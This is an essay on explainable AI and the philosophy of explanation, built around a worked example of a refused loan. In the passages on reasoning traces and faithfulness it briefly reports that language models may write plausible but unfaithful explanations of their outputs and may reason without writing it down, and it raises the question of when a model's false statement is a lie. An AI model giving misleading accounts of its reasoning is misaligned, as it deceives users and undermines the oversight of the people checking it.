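# What Psychology, Sociology and Philosophy Have Contributed to Explaining AI Systems

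## What it means to explain a machine's decision to someone

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and studies explanations of AI systems' outputs for people. It usually produces software that adds something a person can read to a model's output, such as a refused loan or a suspected tumour. The addition might be a ranking of the factors involved or a similar past case. A related term, interpretability, means both the degree to which people can understand how a model works and the research that pursues this. Both XAI and interpretability depend on facts about people, because even an accurate explanation fails if it doesn't help its reader understand. Computer science training includes little about what helps people understand. Philosophers have asked for millennia what an explanation is, and psychologists and sociologists have studied for decades how people give, judge and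 act on explanations.

### Why a trained model is opaque to its makers

A program written by hand contains its programmer's reasons. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article for the French data protection authority, gives a toy example of telling photographs of giraffes from photographs of cats. A programmer measures how much of the animal is neck and writes a rule that labels the photograph "giraffe" if the share is more than 30% and "cat" otherwise. Anyone who asks why the program labelled a photograph "giraffe" can be told that the animal has a long neck, because the programmer knew that giraffes have long necks and based the rule on that.

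Nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to make decisions. The network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose how to arrange the operations, feed the network labelled examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters whenever the output is wrong. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which involved choosing the right label for each photograph from 1,000 options, Geoffrey Hinton's team entered a network with 60 million parameters. It beat the best previous error rate by about ten percentage points, and nobody on the team needed a theory of what a peacock looks like. The developers could inspect every parameter, but they had nothing connecting the arithmetic to an idea about peacocks, because they had never put such an idea into the network.

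The same is true of the much larger language models behind chatbots, whose internal state consists of long lists of numbers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work, and that outsiders are right to be concerned.

Researchers disagree about how opaque neural networks are. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. Preliminary audits of one language model left only about 2–4% of its neurons (the network's basic units) without an explanation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center answered that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to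 Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both could be right, because knowing what a single neuron responds to does not explain how millions of them together produced a particular answer.

Hand-written rules don't guarantee an explanation either. Berkouk and colleagues cite a report on public administrations that cannot explain the results of quite simple rule-based calculations because the code is decades old and programmers have patched it with every change in the law.

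Researchers were working on explanations well before neural networks succeeded. In the 1970s and 1980s, they built expert systems, which were rule-based advisory programs, and some could show their reasoning. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, could display the rules behind its advice. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of social science research on explanation, recounts that this work slowed and later revived. The revival followed deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, called for work on explainable AI. Berkouk and colleagues count more than 15,000 papers since then that contain the phrase, but they report no scientific consensus on any method. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to information about the logic of certain automated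 decisions, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives them a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

### Who is asking

An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know whether the refusal was fair and what to do next. The loan officer, an expert user, wants to know whether to follow the model's recommendation in this case, while the engineer is looking for a bug. Scientists want to know what a network has learned about the world. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, and considers this unacceptable in a science whose goal is understanding.

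These needs can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts the formal, thorough documentation that regulators and auditors want with the simplicity that end users look for. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a company deploying a system may ask whether it cuts costs, while the people it affects may ask whether it discriminates. It also notes that how much an explanation helps has varied with who receives it. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that explanations of individual outputs went mainly to engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and seldom to the people affected by the decisions.

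Even sorting by role is coarse, because one person can want different things at different moments. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) proposes sorting by question instead. A refused applicant, for example, may well ask both "Why not a different prediction?" and "How could this case get a different prediction?"

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the model's output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that did not produce the prediction, which may be worse than having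 no explanation.

An explanation can seem plausible even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found by the standard statistics of the day that parts of its brain were responding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular explanation methods similarly produce plausible-looking accounts of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Language models add a difficulty because they can write fluent explanations of their own outputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human approval may hinder faithful self-explanation.

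Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasons to compare with the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as most important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on differing assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model exists, since any simplification loses information. They suggest that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

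### One refused loan, explained several ways

All of this is easier to see in a model with nothing to hide. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

Score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and two missed payments scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0. The lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

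A *feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. It needs a point of comparison, and the obvious one is the average applicant, who in this example earns 40,000 and has missed one payment.

| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 3 | 4 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −3 × (2 − 1) = −3 |
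| Score | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The shares add up to the whole gap, and missed payments are the larger factor. But the average applicant is only one possible basis for comparison. US credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote official guidance that lets lenders compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. If those who only just passed earn 45,000 on average and have missed two payments, for a score of 3, then income contributes −3 and missed payments contribute nothing. The main reason for the refusal is now income, although the formula and the applicant are the same as before.

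A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output. This case has two simple ones. With one missed payment fewer, the score would have been 6 − 3 = 3, and with an income of 45,000, it would have been 9 − 6 = 3. Either way, the lender would have approved the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed such explanations with European data law in mind, uses an almost identical case and notes that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the closest one. Which one is closest depends on how much income a missed payment is taken to equal. Dropping a payment is the smaller change if it counts as 10,000 of income, but raising income is smaller if it counts as 20,000. Barocas and colleagues observe that lenders who set this equivalence from their own data could give the same person different advice.

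*Example-based* explanations point to other cases. The lender might mention an applicant with the same income and one missed payment who got the loan, or one with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments who scored 1 and was refused.

The remaining kinds of explanation need a bigger model than the loan formula, which has almost no internal workings to describe. A *concept-based* explanation describes what happens inside a network in terms of ideas that people have or could learn. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, by solving board puzzles without any verbal explanation. According to Newsroom America, the grandmasters got better at the puzzles, but it was hard to judge how fully they understood the concepts.

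A *reasoning trace* is the text that a language model produces before its answer. If the lender used a language model, the trace might read like a conscientious loan officer's notes and still not be faithful. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), faithfulness depends on whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision-making. The steps may leave out a good deal of it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

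Finally, a *mechanistic* account identifies the internal parts and interactions that produce a model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such accounts of neural networks. The loan model's one-line formula is a complete mechanistic account of it. Nobody has one for a large language model, and Lindsey describes how Anthropic's team, which long aimed mainly for full understanding, has moved towards work more immediately useful for safety. One method from this research appears in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a network's internal numbers in words and another to recover the numbers from the description. They found the descriptions informative, but acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

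### What the formula leaves open

The attributions, counterfactuals and examples above are all faithful to the formula, as anyone can check by hand. "You have not been in your job long enough" sounds like something a bank would say, but it is false because the formula has no input for time in a job. Faithfulness therefore rules out some explanations, but neither faithfulness nor the formula itself determines which of the remaining ones to give.

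The choice depends on the applicant. Someone with an offer of better-paid work can use the counterfactual about income. Someone whose older missed payment is about to drop off the record would benefit more from hearing about that. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment may want to know what counted most heavily against her, rather than get advice. Barocas and colleagues connect these wishes with two things a lender might owe people, a justification of the decision or guidance for next time. They find "no natural way to choose" between the two styles of explanation, and warn that advice about whatever is easiest to change can conceal that a decision depended on something the person cannot change, such as race.

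An explanation can also mislead by what it omits. Suppose the lender mentions only income. The applicant takes a second job, raises her income to 45,000, and in the rush misses a third payment. Her new score is 9 − 9 = 0, the same as before. The lender's statement was true, but it misled her because she assumed that whatever the lender left out was unimportant. To foresee this, the lender would need something that further study of the formula can't provide, a theory of the person asking: what she is trying to do, what she already believes, what she can change, and what she will infer from an omission.

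### Trust and reliance

The loan officer has a different problem, which is deciding when to follow the model. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is acting on its output, which an observer can record. Overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong. If the model makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right, an officer who follows all 100 overrelies on the 20 wrong ones, and an officer who follows the 80 and overrules the 20 shows appropriate reliance. The first officer may not trust the model at all, and may follow it only because overruling it means filling in a form. An explanation that makes the officer readier to accept every recommendation will increase reliance on the bad ones as well as the good, so a rise in trust or acceptance does not prove that the explanation helped.

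### What different kinds of evidence can show

A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to how the model works. They imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model works. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. The thought experiment cannot establish how often real explanations behave this way.

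Laboratory studies of how people explain things to one another show what people ask for and what satisfies them. People may not want the same from a machine, and a satisfying explanation may still be false. Controlled experiments test AI explanations more directly. If researchers show the explanation to a random half of the participants, they can attribute a difference in decisions to the explanation, at least for that task and those participants. The result may not apply to a loan officer with a queue and a manager, who has more at stake than a volunteer judging invented loans for an hour.

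Researchers who observe workplaces can see details such as queues, managers and explanations that nobody opens, but they usually study only a few sites and have no comparison group. Counts of the literature show what researchers publish, cite and test, though the results depend on the search. The figure of 15,000 papers, for example, covers those that contain a particular phrase and does not measure how many are good. Case histories of joint projects can trace how a collaboration unfolded and where the participants think it went wrong. They cannot show whether a different arrangement would have gone better, because nobody can run the same project twice.

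## Philosophers on what makes an explanation, and whether machine learning needs one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that a field guide can describe a bird accurately without explaining anything that a biologist wants explained. Philosophers of science have spent most of a century trying to say what distinguishes an explanation from an accurate description. Their answers are relevant to the refused loan, because the lender can make many true statements about the formula, but the applicant wants one that explains the refusal.

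### Derivation from laws

The modern debate started with Carl Hempel, who in a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim treated an explanation as a logical argument whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the conclusion would not follow. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, so it can help to explain why a particular sample of gas expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may also be true, but only by accident, so it can't help to explain why a particular member is bald. Hempel thought that explanations give understanding because anyone who knew the premises would have expected the event.

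The refusal fits Hempel's pattern. The lender refuses everyone who scores below 3, this applicant scored 0, and so the lender refused her. The lender's rule is not a law of nature, but it has no exceptions inside the program. A neural network also fits, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends, and anyone with enough patience could derive its output from its input by arithmetic. For the ImageNet network, with its 60 million parameters, that derivation would be true and complete but useless to any reader, so explaining a neural network takes more than meeting Hempel's conditions.

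Philosophers found this problem in much simpler cases. When the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can use the laws of light to derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both derivations meet Hempel's conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. The loan formula has the same problem. Given a score of 0 and an income of 30,000, we can use the equation 0 = 2 × 3 − 3 × (missed payments) to work out that she missed two payments, but her score doesn't explain why she missed them.

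Wesley Salmon added a case about irrelevance. No man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them, so he does not get pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills are not why he doesn't get pregnant.

### Finding the causes that matter

Salmon argued that explanations must cite causes. The flagpole explains the shadow, and not the reverse, because the flagpole causes the shadow. In 1971 he tried to define causation in terms of probabilities. Taking the pills changes a woman's probability of pregnancy, while a man's is zero with or without them, so the pills are irrelevant for Jones. But different arrangements of causes can produce the same probabilities. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, not because the barometer causes the storm.

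In 1984 Salmon turned to physical processes instead. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, but a distortion made at one point in a moving shadow disappears as the shadow moves on. Salmon therefore counted a baseball in flight as a causal process, but not a moving shadow. On his account, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it and the points where they met.

Christopher Hitchcock showed that tracing a causal process does not reveal which of its features are relevant to the outcome. A billiard ball carries both momentum and a smudge of chalk across the table, but only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. Jones's pills likewise dissolve, enter his blood and break down in an unbroken causal process, but that process is irrelevant to his not being pregnant. Salmon conceded in 1997 that causal processes alone do not determine what is relevant. An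 engineer who traced every operation in the lender's computer would have the same problem. The program reads the applicant's name, stores it and prints it on the letter, but tracing these steps would not show that a different name would have left the score at 0.

James Woodward built his account on that kind of test. His *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) proposes that explanatory relationships are those that someone could in principle use for manipulation and control. His central notion is an *intervention*, which changes one variable in such a way that any change in a second comes only through the first. To test whether barometer readings explain storms, Woodward imagines choosing the readings with a random number generator and driving a nail through the dial to hold each one. The storms would come and go regardless, so the readings don't explain them. According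 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), an explanation in this sense answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The pills fail this test because Jones would not have become pregnant without them either.

For Woodward, a generalization can explain without being a law if it keeps holding under some range of interventions. He calls this property *invariance*, and it comes in degrees. Hooke's law, for example, has exceptions because it fails when a spring is stretched too far, but it explains the spring's pull within the range where it holds.

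This account suits computer models unusually well. An engineer can rerun a model with one input changed and everything else the same, which a doctor can't do with a patient's life. A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a rerun. Changing the number of missed payments in a borrower's file shows how the model behaves, but not whether people who miss fewer payments are more likely to repay. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may use age only to remove age-related variation from other inputs, even though age itself does not predict default. An attribution method may then mark age as important, which is right about the model but misleading about borrowers.

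Woodward's test also counts more factors as explanatory than anyone would want to hear about. A higher income, fewer missed payments, a lower cut-off or different weights in the formula would each have turned the refusal into an approval, so all of them qualify. In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, but this definition doesn't settle which information the applicant should get.

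### An answer to a question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different questions. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this conductor warped and another didn't, why it is warped now when it used to be straight, or what purpose the shape serves in the power station. The context, rather than the causal facts, determines which alternatives are being compared and what kind of answer is relevant. He concluded that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and that earlier accounts had failed because they left out the context.

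Van Fraassen applied this even to the flagpole. In his story, a man chose a tower's height so that its shadow would reach a certain length, and in that context the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics including Philip Kitcher and Salmon answered that the builder's desire for the shadow explains the height, and that the desire came before the tower. Kitcher and Salmon also objected that if context alone decides which kinds of answer are relevant, an astrologer could explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules out astrology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting account rather deflationary, since it gives little guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but dispute whether it explains something.

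A refused loan is an easier case for van Fraassen's account than a disputed scientific theory, because the bank's formula determines which answers are true. The applicant's interests determine only which question she is asking. An answer that blamed her star sign would be false even if she believed in astrology. The account becomes dangerous only if the explainer also uses the listener's interests, instead of the formula, to decide which answer to give, which is how plausible but unfaithful explanations arise.

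### Why this rather than that

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton examines how the explanation of an event depends on the alternative it is compared with. He begins with a famine in India, which an Indian peasant explains by the drought and a World Health Organization official explains by the government's failure to stock enough food. The peasant is asking why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the official is asking why it happened in India rather than in other countries. An answer to "why this rather than that?" is a *contrastive explanation*, and the "that" is called the *foil*.

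Lewis had proposed a test for such answers, which is that they must cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and the invitation from Monash explains why, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to be among friends doesn't explain the choice, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton found a counterexample. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The invitation from Monash would still pass the test, since it could not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash.

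Lipton's own condition is that explaining why one thing happened rather than another (the foil) requires citing a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The invitation from Monash explains the choice of Monash over Oxford only if Oxford sent none. The idea resembles a controlled experiment, in which a scientist compares two cases that differ in only one respect.

Two comparisons show how this works for the loan.

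| | Income (tens of thousands) | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant this year | 3 | 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Refused |
| Her neighbour | 3 | 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 | Approved |
| Applicant last year | 4.5 | 2 | 9 − 6 = 3 | Approved |

If she asks why she was refused when her neighbour was approved, the answer is her missed payments. Her low income also contributed to the refusal, but her neighbour's income is just as low, so it cannot explain the difference. If she asks why she was refused this year when she was approved last year, the answer is her income, because she had two missed payments last year as well. Both explanations of the decision are correct, but each answers only one of the questions.

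The foils also determine which of the two simple counterfactuals to give her, the one about missed payments or the one about income. Lipton observes that a foil holds fixed whatever the two cases share. Comparing her with the neighbour holds income fixed and lets missed payments vary, while comparing her with herself last year does the reverse. Feature attributions also contain foils, though they are seldom labelled as such. The average applicant and the applicant who only just passed were both foils. A lender that reports a "main reason" without naming the comparison has answered a contrastive question without telling the applicant which one.

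Lipton's condition can also be used to identify a bad explanation. Afroogh and colleagues recount an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an explanation method gave nearly identical explanations for labelling an image of a dog "husky" and for labelling it "flute". The method therefore could not explain why the answer was "husky" rather than "flute".

Lipton admitted that his condition was too simple as it stood. One problem, which matters a good deal for machine learning, is that real cases seldom differ in just one respect. Suppose the applicant compares herself with a colleague who differs in both income and missed payments. The colleague earns 40,000, has missed one payment and scores 8 − 3 = 5. With a one-line formula, anyone can test each difference separately. The colleague's income with the applicant's two missed payments would give 8 − 6 = 2, still a refusal,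 while the applicant's income with the colleague's single missed payment would give 3. Missed payments are therefore the better answer. This kind of test is impractical for two photographs, which may differ in every pixel, because nobody can try every combination of pixels.

Even so, Lipton explains better than Hempel why a complete derivation of a network's output is unsatisfying. He imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full explanation of the smoke in Hempel's style. The explanation may be of little help, because many of the causes of the smoke also make the car run, and removing the wrong one would stop the engine. He needs to know why the car smokes rather than running normally. Similarly, an engineer whose network has mislabelled a photograph has every parameter but cannot tell which of them made the difference between the wrong label and the right one.

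Philosophers still argue about whether all scientific explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* sets out a compatibilist view on which the dispute is merely about language. A lender doesn't need to settle the dispute to explain a decision. Applicants often have an alternative outcome in mind, and psychologists can test whether people generally do.

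### Understanding from something less than the truth

Hempel required every premise of an explanation to be true. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that explanations of many machine-learning models cannot meet this requirement, and that XAI should aim at understanding instead. People can often understand a complicated thing through a simpler approximation of it. For a neural network, this might be a short list of rules that gives the same output in most cases. Such explanations are *post-hoc*, meaning that researchers add them to a finished model. Páez concludes that approximations give the best understanding of a model as a whole, and that post-hoc explanation is impossible without them.

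In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher considers how much falsehood an explanation can contain. Critics had objected that a separate, simpler model works quite differently from the original, so its "explanations" are mere rationalizations. Fleisher answers that scientists rely on false models all the time. A physicist who treats a slope as frictionless knows that it isn't, and still understands why the ball rolls down. Michael Strevens's explanation of why this can work, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a false assumption does no harm if it concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome. It can even be informative, because it shows which things make no difference.

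The defence is good, but the same idealization of the same model can be acceptable for one person and misleading for another. Suppose the lender also subtracted 0.1 from the score of anyone who had moved house in the past year. "Only income and missed payments count" would then be false. For the refused applicant it would be a harmless idealization, since a difference of 0.1 could not lift her score from 0 to 3. For the neighbour, who passed with exactly 3, it would conceal the only other fact that could have led to his refusal. Afroogh and colleagues note that approximate explanations tend to be less accurate near the boundary between one decision and another, which is exactly where people would need them.

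Páez and Fleisher are concerned with understanding the model, but scientists usually want to understand the world. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle for them is a lack of evidence connecting the patterns the model has found with the phenomenon they are studying, not the model's opacity. She calls this lack *link uncertainty*. A network that classifies photographs of skin lesions can add to medical understanding even though nobody can follow its workings, because dermatologists already have good evidence linking the look of a mole to melanoma. A network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces has no comparable evidence behind it. Its predictions could be accurate without teaching anyone anything about orientation, since they might depend on grooming or pose.

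Transparency doesn't remove link uncertainty. Anyone can see from the loan formula that a missed payment subtracts 3 points, but the lender would need evidence about borrowers to know whether people who miss payments are less likely to repay, and why.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Carlos Zednik sorts the questions that different audiences ask, using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system covers what it does and why, how it does it, and where in the machinery this happens. Zednik matches these questions to the people with a stake in the system. Roughly, a loan officer needs to know what the model does with an application, an applicant wants to know why it leads to a refusal, and an engineer repairing a fault needs to know how and where. The scheme is coarser than Lipton's, because the applicant's "why"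 doesn't separate a comparison with the neighbour from a comparison with last year. But it does give an engineer a reason, which an applicant may not have, to look inside the network.

### The case for doing without explanations

Other philosophers think the demand for explanation is often misplaced. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the notion of interpretability is unclear and that people seldom want it for its own sake. They want, for example, to justify relying on a system or to find out whether it discriminates, and they may have other ways of doing so. An auditor who suspects that a lender treats women unfairly can use records of its decisions to compare the refusal rates of men and women with similar finances, without examining how the model works internally.

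In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London draws on medicine to argue that when knowledge of causes is unreliable, it can matter more that a system gives accurate results, and that researchers have tested them, than that anyone can explain how it reaches them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although how it works remains uncertain. Medical theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be wrong.

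Juan Durán developed the theory of knowledge behind this position. He and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation they cannot follow, if a reliable process produced them. Evidence of reliability can come from checks on the software, tests of whether the results hold up under different assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán later applied the argument to medical AI with Karin Jongsma. The position is less radical than it may sound, because most of what anybody knows rests on processes they can't inspect, including their own eyesight.

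Afroogh and colleagues, nearly fifty researchers from computer science, philosophy and other fields, go furthest. They would largely replace post-hoc explanation with verification, in which qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their model is the trust that patients place in doctors and pharmacists. Patients take acetaminophen (paracetamol), for example, although after decades of safe use even experts do not fully understand how it works. AI systems would need standard tests in each field, review panels, certificates of performance under controlled conditions and continuing records of accuracy in different settings. People without expertise would rely on outputs checked by experts they already trust.

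Their argument is narrower than their title suggests. They object only to explanations added to an opaque model to win or adjust its users' trust. They do not object to models simple enough to understand directly, and they want developers to keep using XAI tools to find faults and study how models work, under the more modest name of model-centred interpretability.

Part of their argument is that a detailed account of a neural network is too complicated for most users, while a simple one leaves out or distorts what the network does. This is a real difficulty, but only for people who need a detailed account of the whole network. The applicant's question about her neighbour was narrow enough to have a short answer that was also exactly true. Researchers have to find out, for each large network, whether narrow questions about it have equally short and faithful answers.

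They also offer a formal argument that post-hoc explanation defeats itself. Suppose a simpler model, M₂, explains an opaque model, M₁. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, then M₁ was interpretable after all and needed no explaining. If M₂ falls short, its relation to M₁ is obscure, so a third model M₃ must explain that relation, a fourth must explain M₃, and so on without end. Neither half of the argument is convincing. A successful explanation does make further explanation unnecessary, but that no more defeats explanation than a successful cure defeats medicine. And an imperfect approximation doesn't need a further model to explain it, only measurements of how often and where it goes wrong, like those people make of weather forecasts and maps. Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree is enough to stop the regress.

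The empirical part of the case is stronger. Afroogh and colleagues collect studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, and those findings would stand even if every formal argument failed. They also acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Experts have biases, reviews can become bottlenecks, powerful interests could capture the reviewers, and a new divide could open between people with access to certified experts and people without it.

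### What each side wins

Reliability is a better guide than explanation for deciding whether to adopt a system. A hospital choosing software to read scans should care more about how often it misses a tumour than about how reasonable its explanations sound. This holds as long as the hospital eventually learns which readings were right and its new patients resemble those the software was tested on. Under those conditions, London and Durán are right that an explanation adds little, and a bad one could do harm.

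Comparing outcomes across groups also detects discrimination better than explanations do, much as Krishnan argues. Afroogh and colleagues cite work in which explanations failed to reveal the social biases behind clearly biased decisions. They also cite a case in which an explanation suggested that a criminal justice model depended on race when it more likely depended on age. An auditor who compared refusal rates would at least find the disparity, but removing it requires an explanation of which inputs produce it.

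The refused applicant is in a different position. Suppose that 95% of the people the lender approves repay their loans. That figure doesn't cover her, because she was refused. The lender has no comparable figure for refusals, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The comparison with medicine fails here, since a drug trial follows the patients who go without the drug as well as those who take it. Even from a perfect record of past refusals, she couldn't tell whether hers was a mistake.

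An explanation can give her something to check. If the lender tells her that it refused the loan because of two missed payments, she may notice that one of them belongs to another customer with the same name. With the record corrected, she scores 6 − 3 = 3, and the lender approves the loan. Afroogh and colleagues themselves say that one aim of post-hoc explanations is to help people contest incorrect decisions, but most of their evidence concerns trust and reliance. They might prefer that an expert review her case, but the expert would also need to know that missed payments led to the refusal before thinking to check them.

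Changes in conditions also take time to show up in reliability figures. In Woodward's terms, a track record is a generalization whose range of invariance nobody knows. It holds for the conditions in which someone collected it, but the figure doesn't show which of those conditions matter. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow rather than signs of the disease. Someone who knew this would expect trouble as soon as a hospital reorganized its wards, but with only the accuracy figure they would have to wait for errors to accumulate.

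Continued testing would eventually catch the failure. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a lender has to wait years for defaults. If a lender began letting customers in difficulty postpone payments, and its software recorded every postponed payment as missed, it would start refusing sound borrowers. Refused borrowers have no loans to repay, so the lender's figures might never show the error. The first few applicants to learn that "missed payments" had counted against them could report it that week.

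The argument from contesting decisions supports only explanations faithful enough to act on, not ones that are merely plausible. If the lender's software cited the applicant's income when the wrongly recorded missed payments had made the difference, she would dispute the wrong record and lose, and the faulty entries would remain. This gives the lender a reason to use a simple formula where it predicts nearly as well as an opaque network, which both the applicant and the critics of post-hoc explanation want.

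## Philosophical analysis of research on the insides of neural networks

A simple formula may be able to replace a lender's network, but no known formula can do what a large language model does. Anyone who wants a faithful explanation of a language model's answers therefore has to study the network itself, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that these researchers face questions on which philosophers of science, mind and language have already done useful work. The paper discusses three: what a network's parts are, what those parts represent, and when a model's false statement is a lie.

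### What a mechanism is

Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organized to produce a phenomenon. For the circulation of the blood, the parts include the heart's chambers, valves and muscle. The muscle must contract and the valves must open and close in a certain order to keep the blood moving in one direction. Someone who understands this knows where to intervene when something goes wrong, because a leaking valve and a weak muscle need different treatment. Mechanistic explanations therefore give people information they could use for control, which Woodward wanted from any explanation.

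Researchers also need a clear description of the phenomenon before they look for its parts. Those who study the insides of networks tend to consider the study of behaviour inferior to their own work. Williams and colleagues answer that behaviour, especially errors, can suggest which mechanism to look for. A child who says that 47 + 38 is 75 has probably added each column correctly and forgotten to carry the 1. A language model's mistakes can likewise narrow down the methods it might be using.

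### How researchers look for the parts

Many of a network's neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In one well-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network can represent more things than it has neurons by using a different pattern across many neurons for each thing. Researchers use the word *feature* for either the thing represented or the pattern that represents it.

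Researchers often find such patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the first one's activations (the numbers its neurons produce for a given input). One half converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. The other half rebuilds the original activations from the nonzero entries. Each entry stands for a fixed pattern across the neurons, and researchers name it by checking which inputs make it large. For example, they call an entry a Golden Gate Bridge feature if it is large for mentions of the bridge and for little else.

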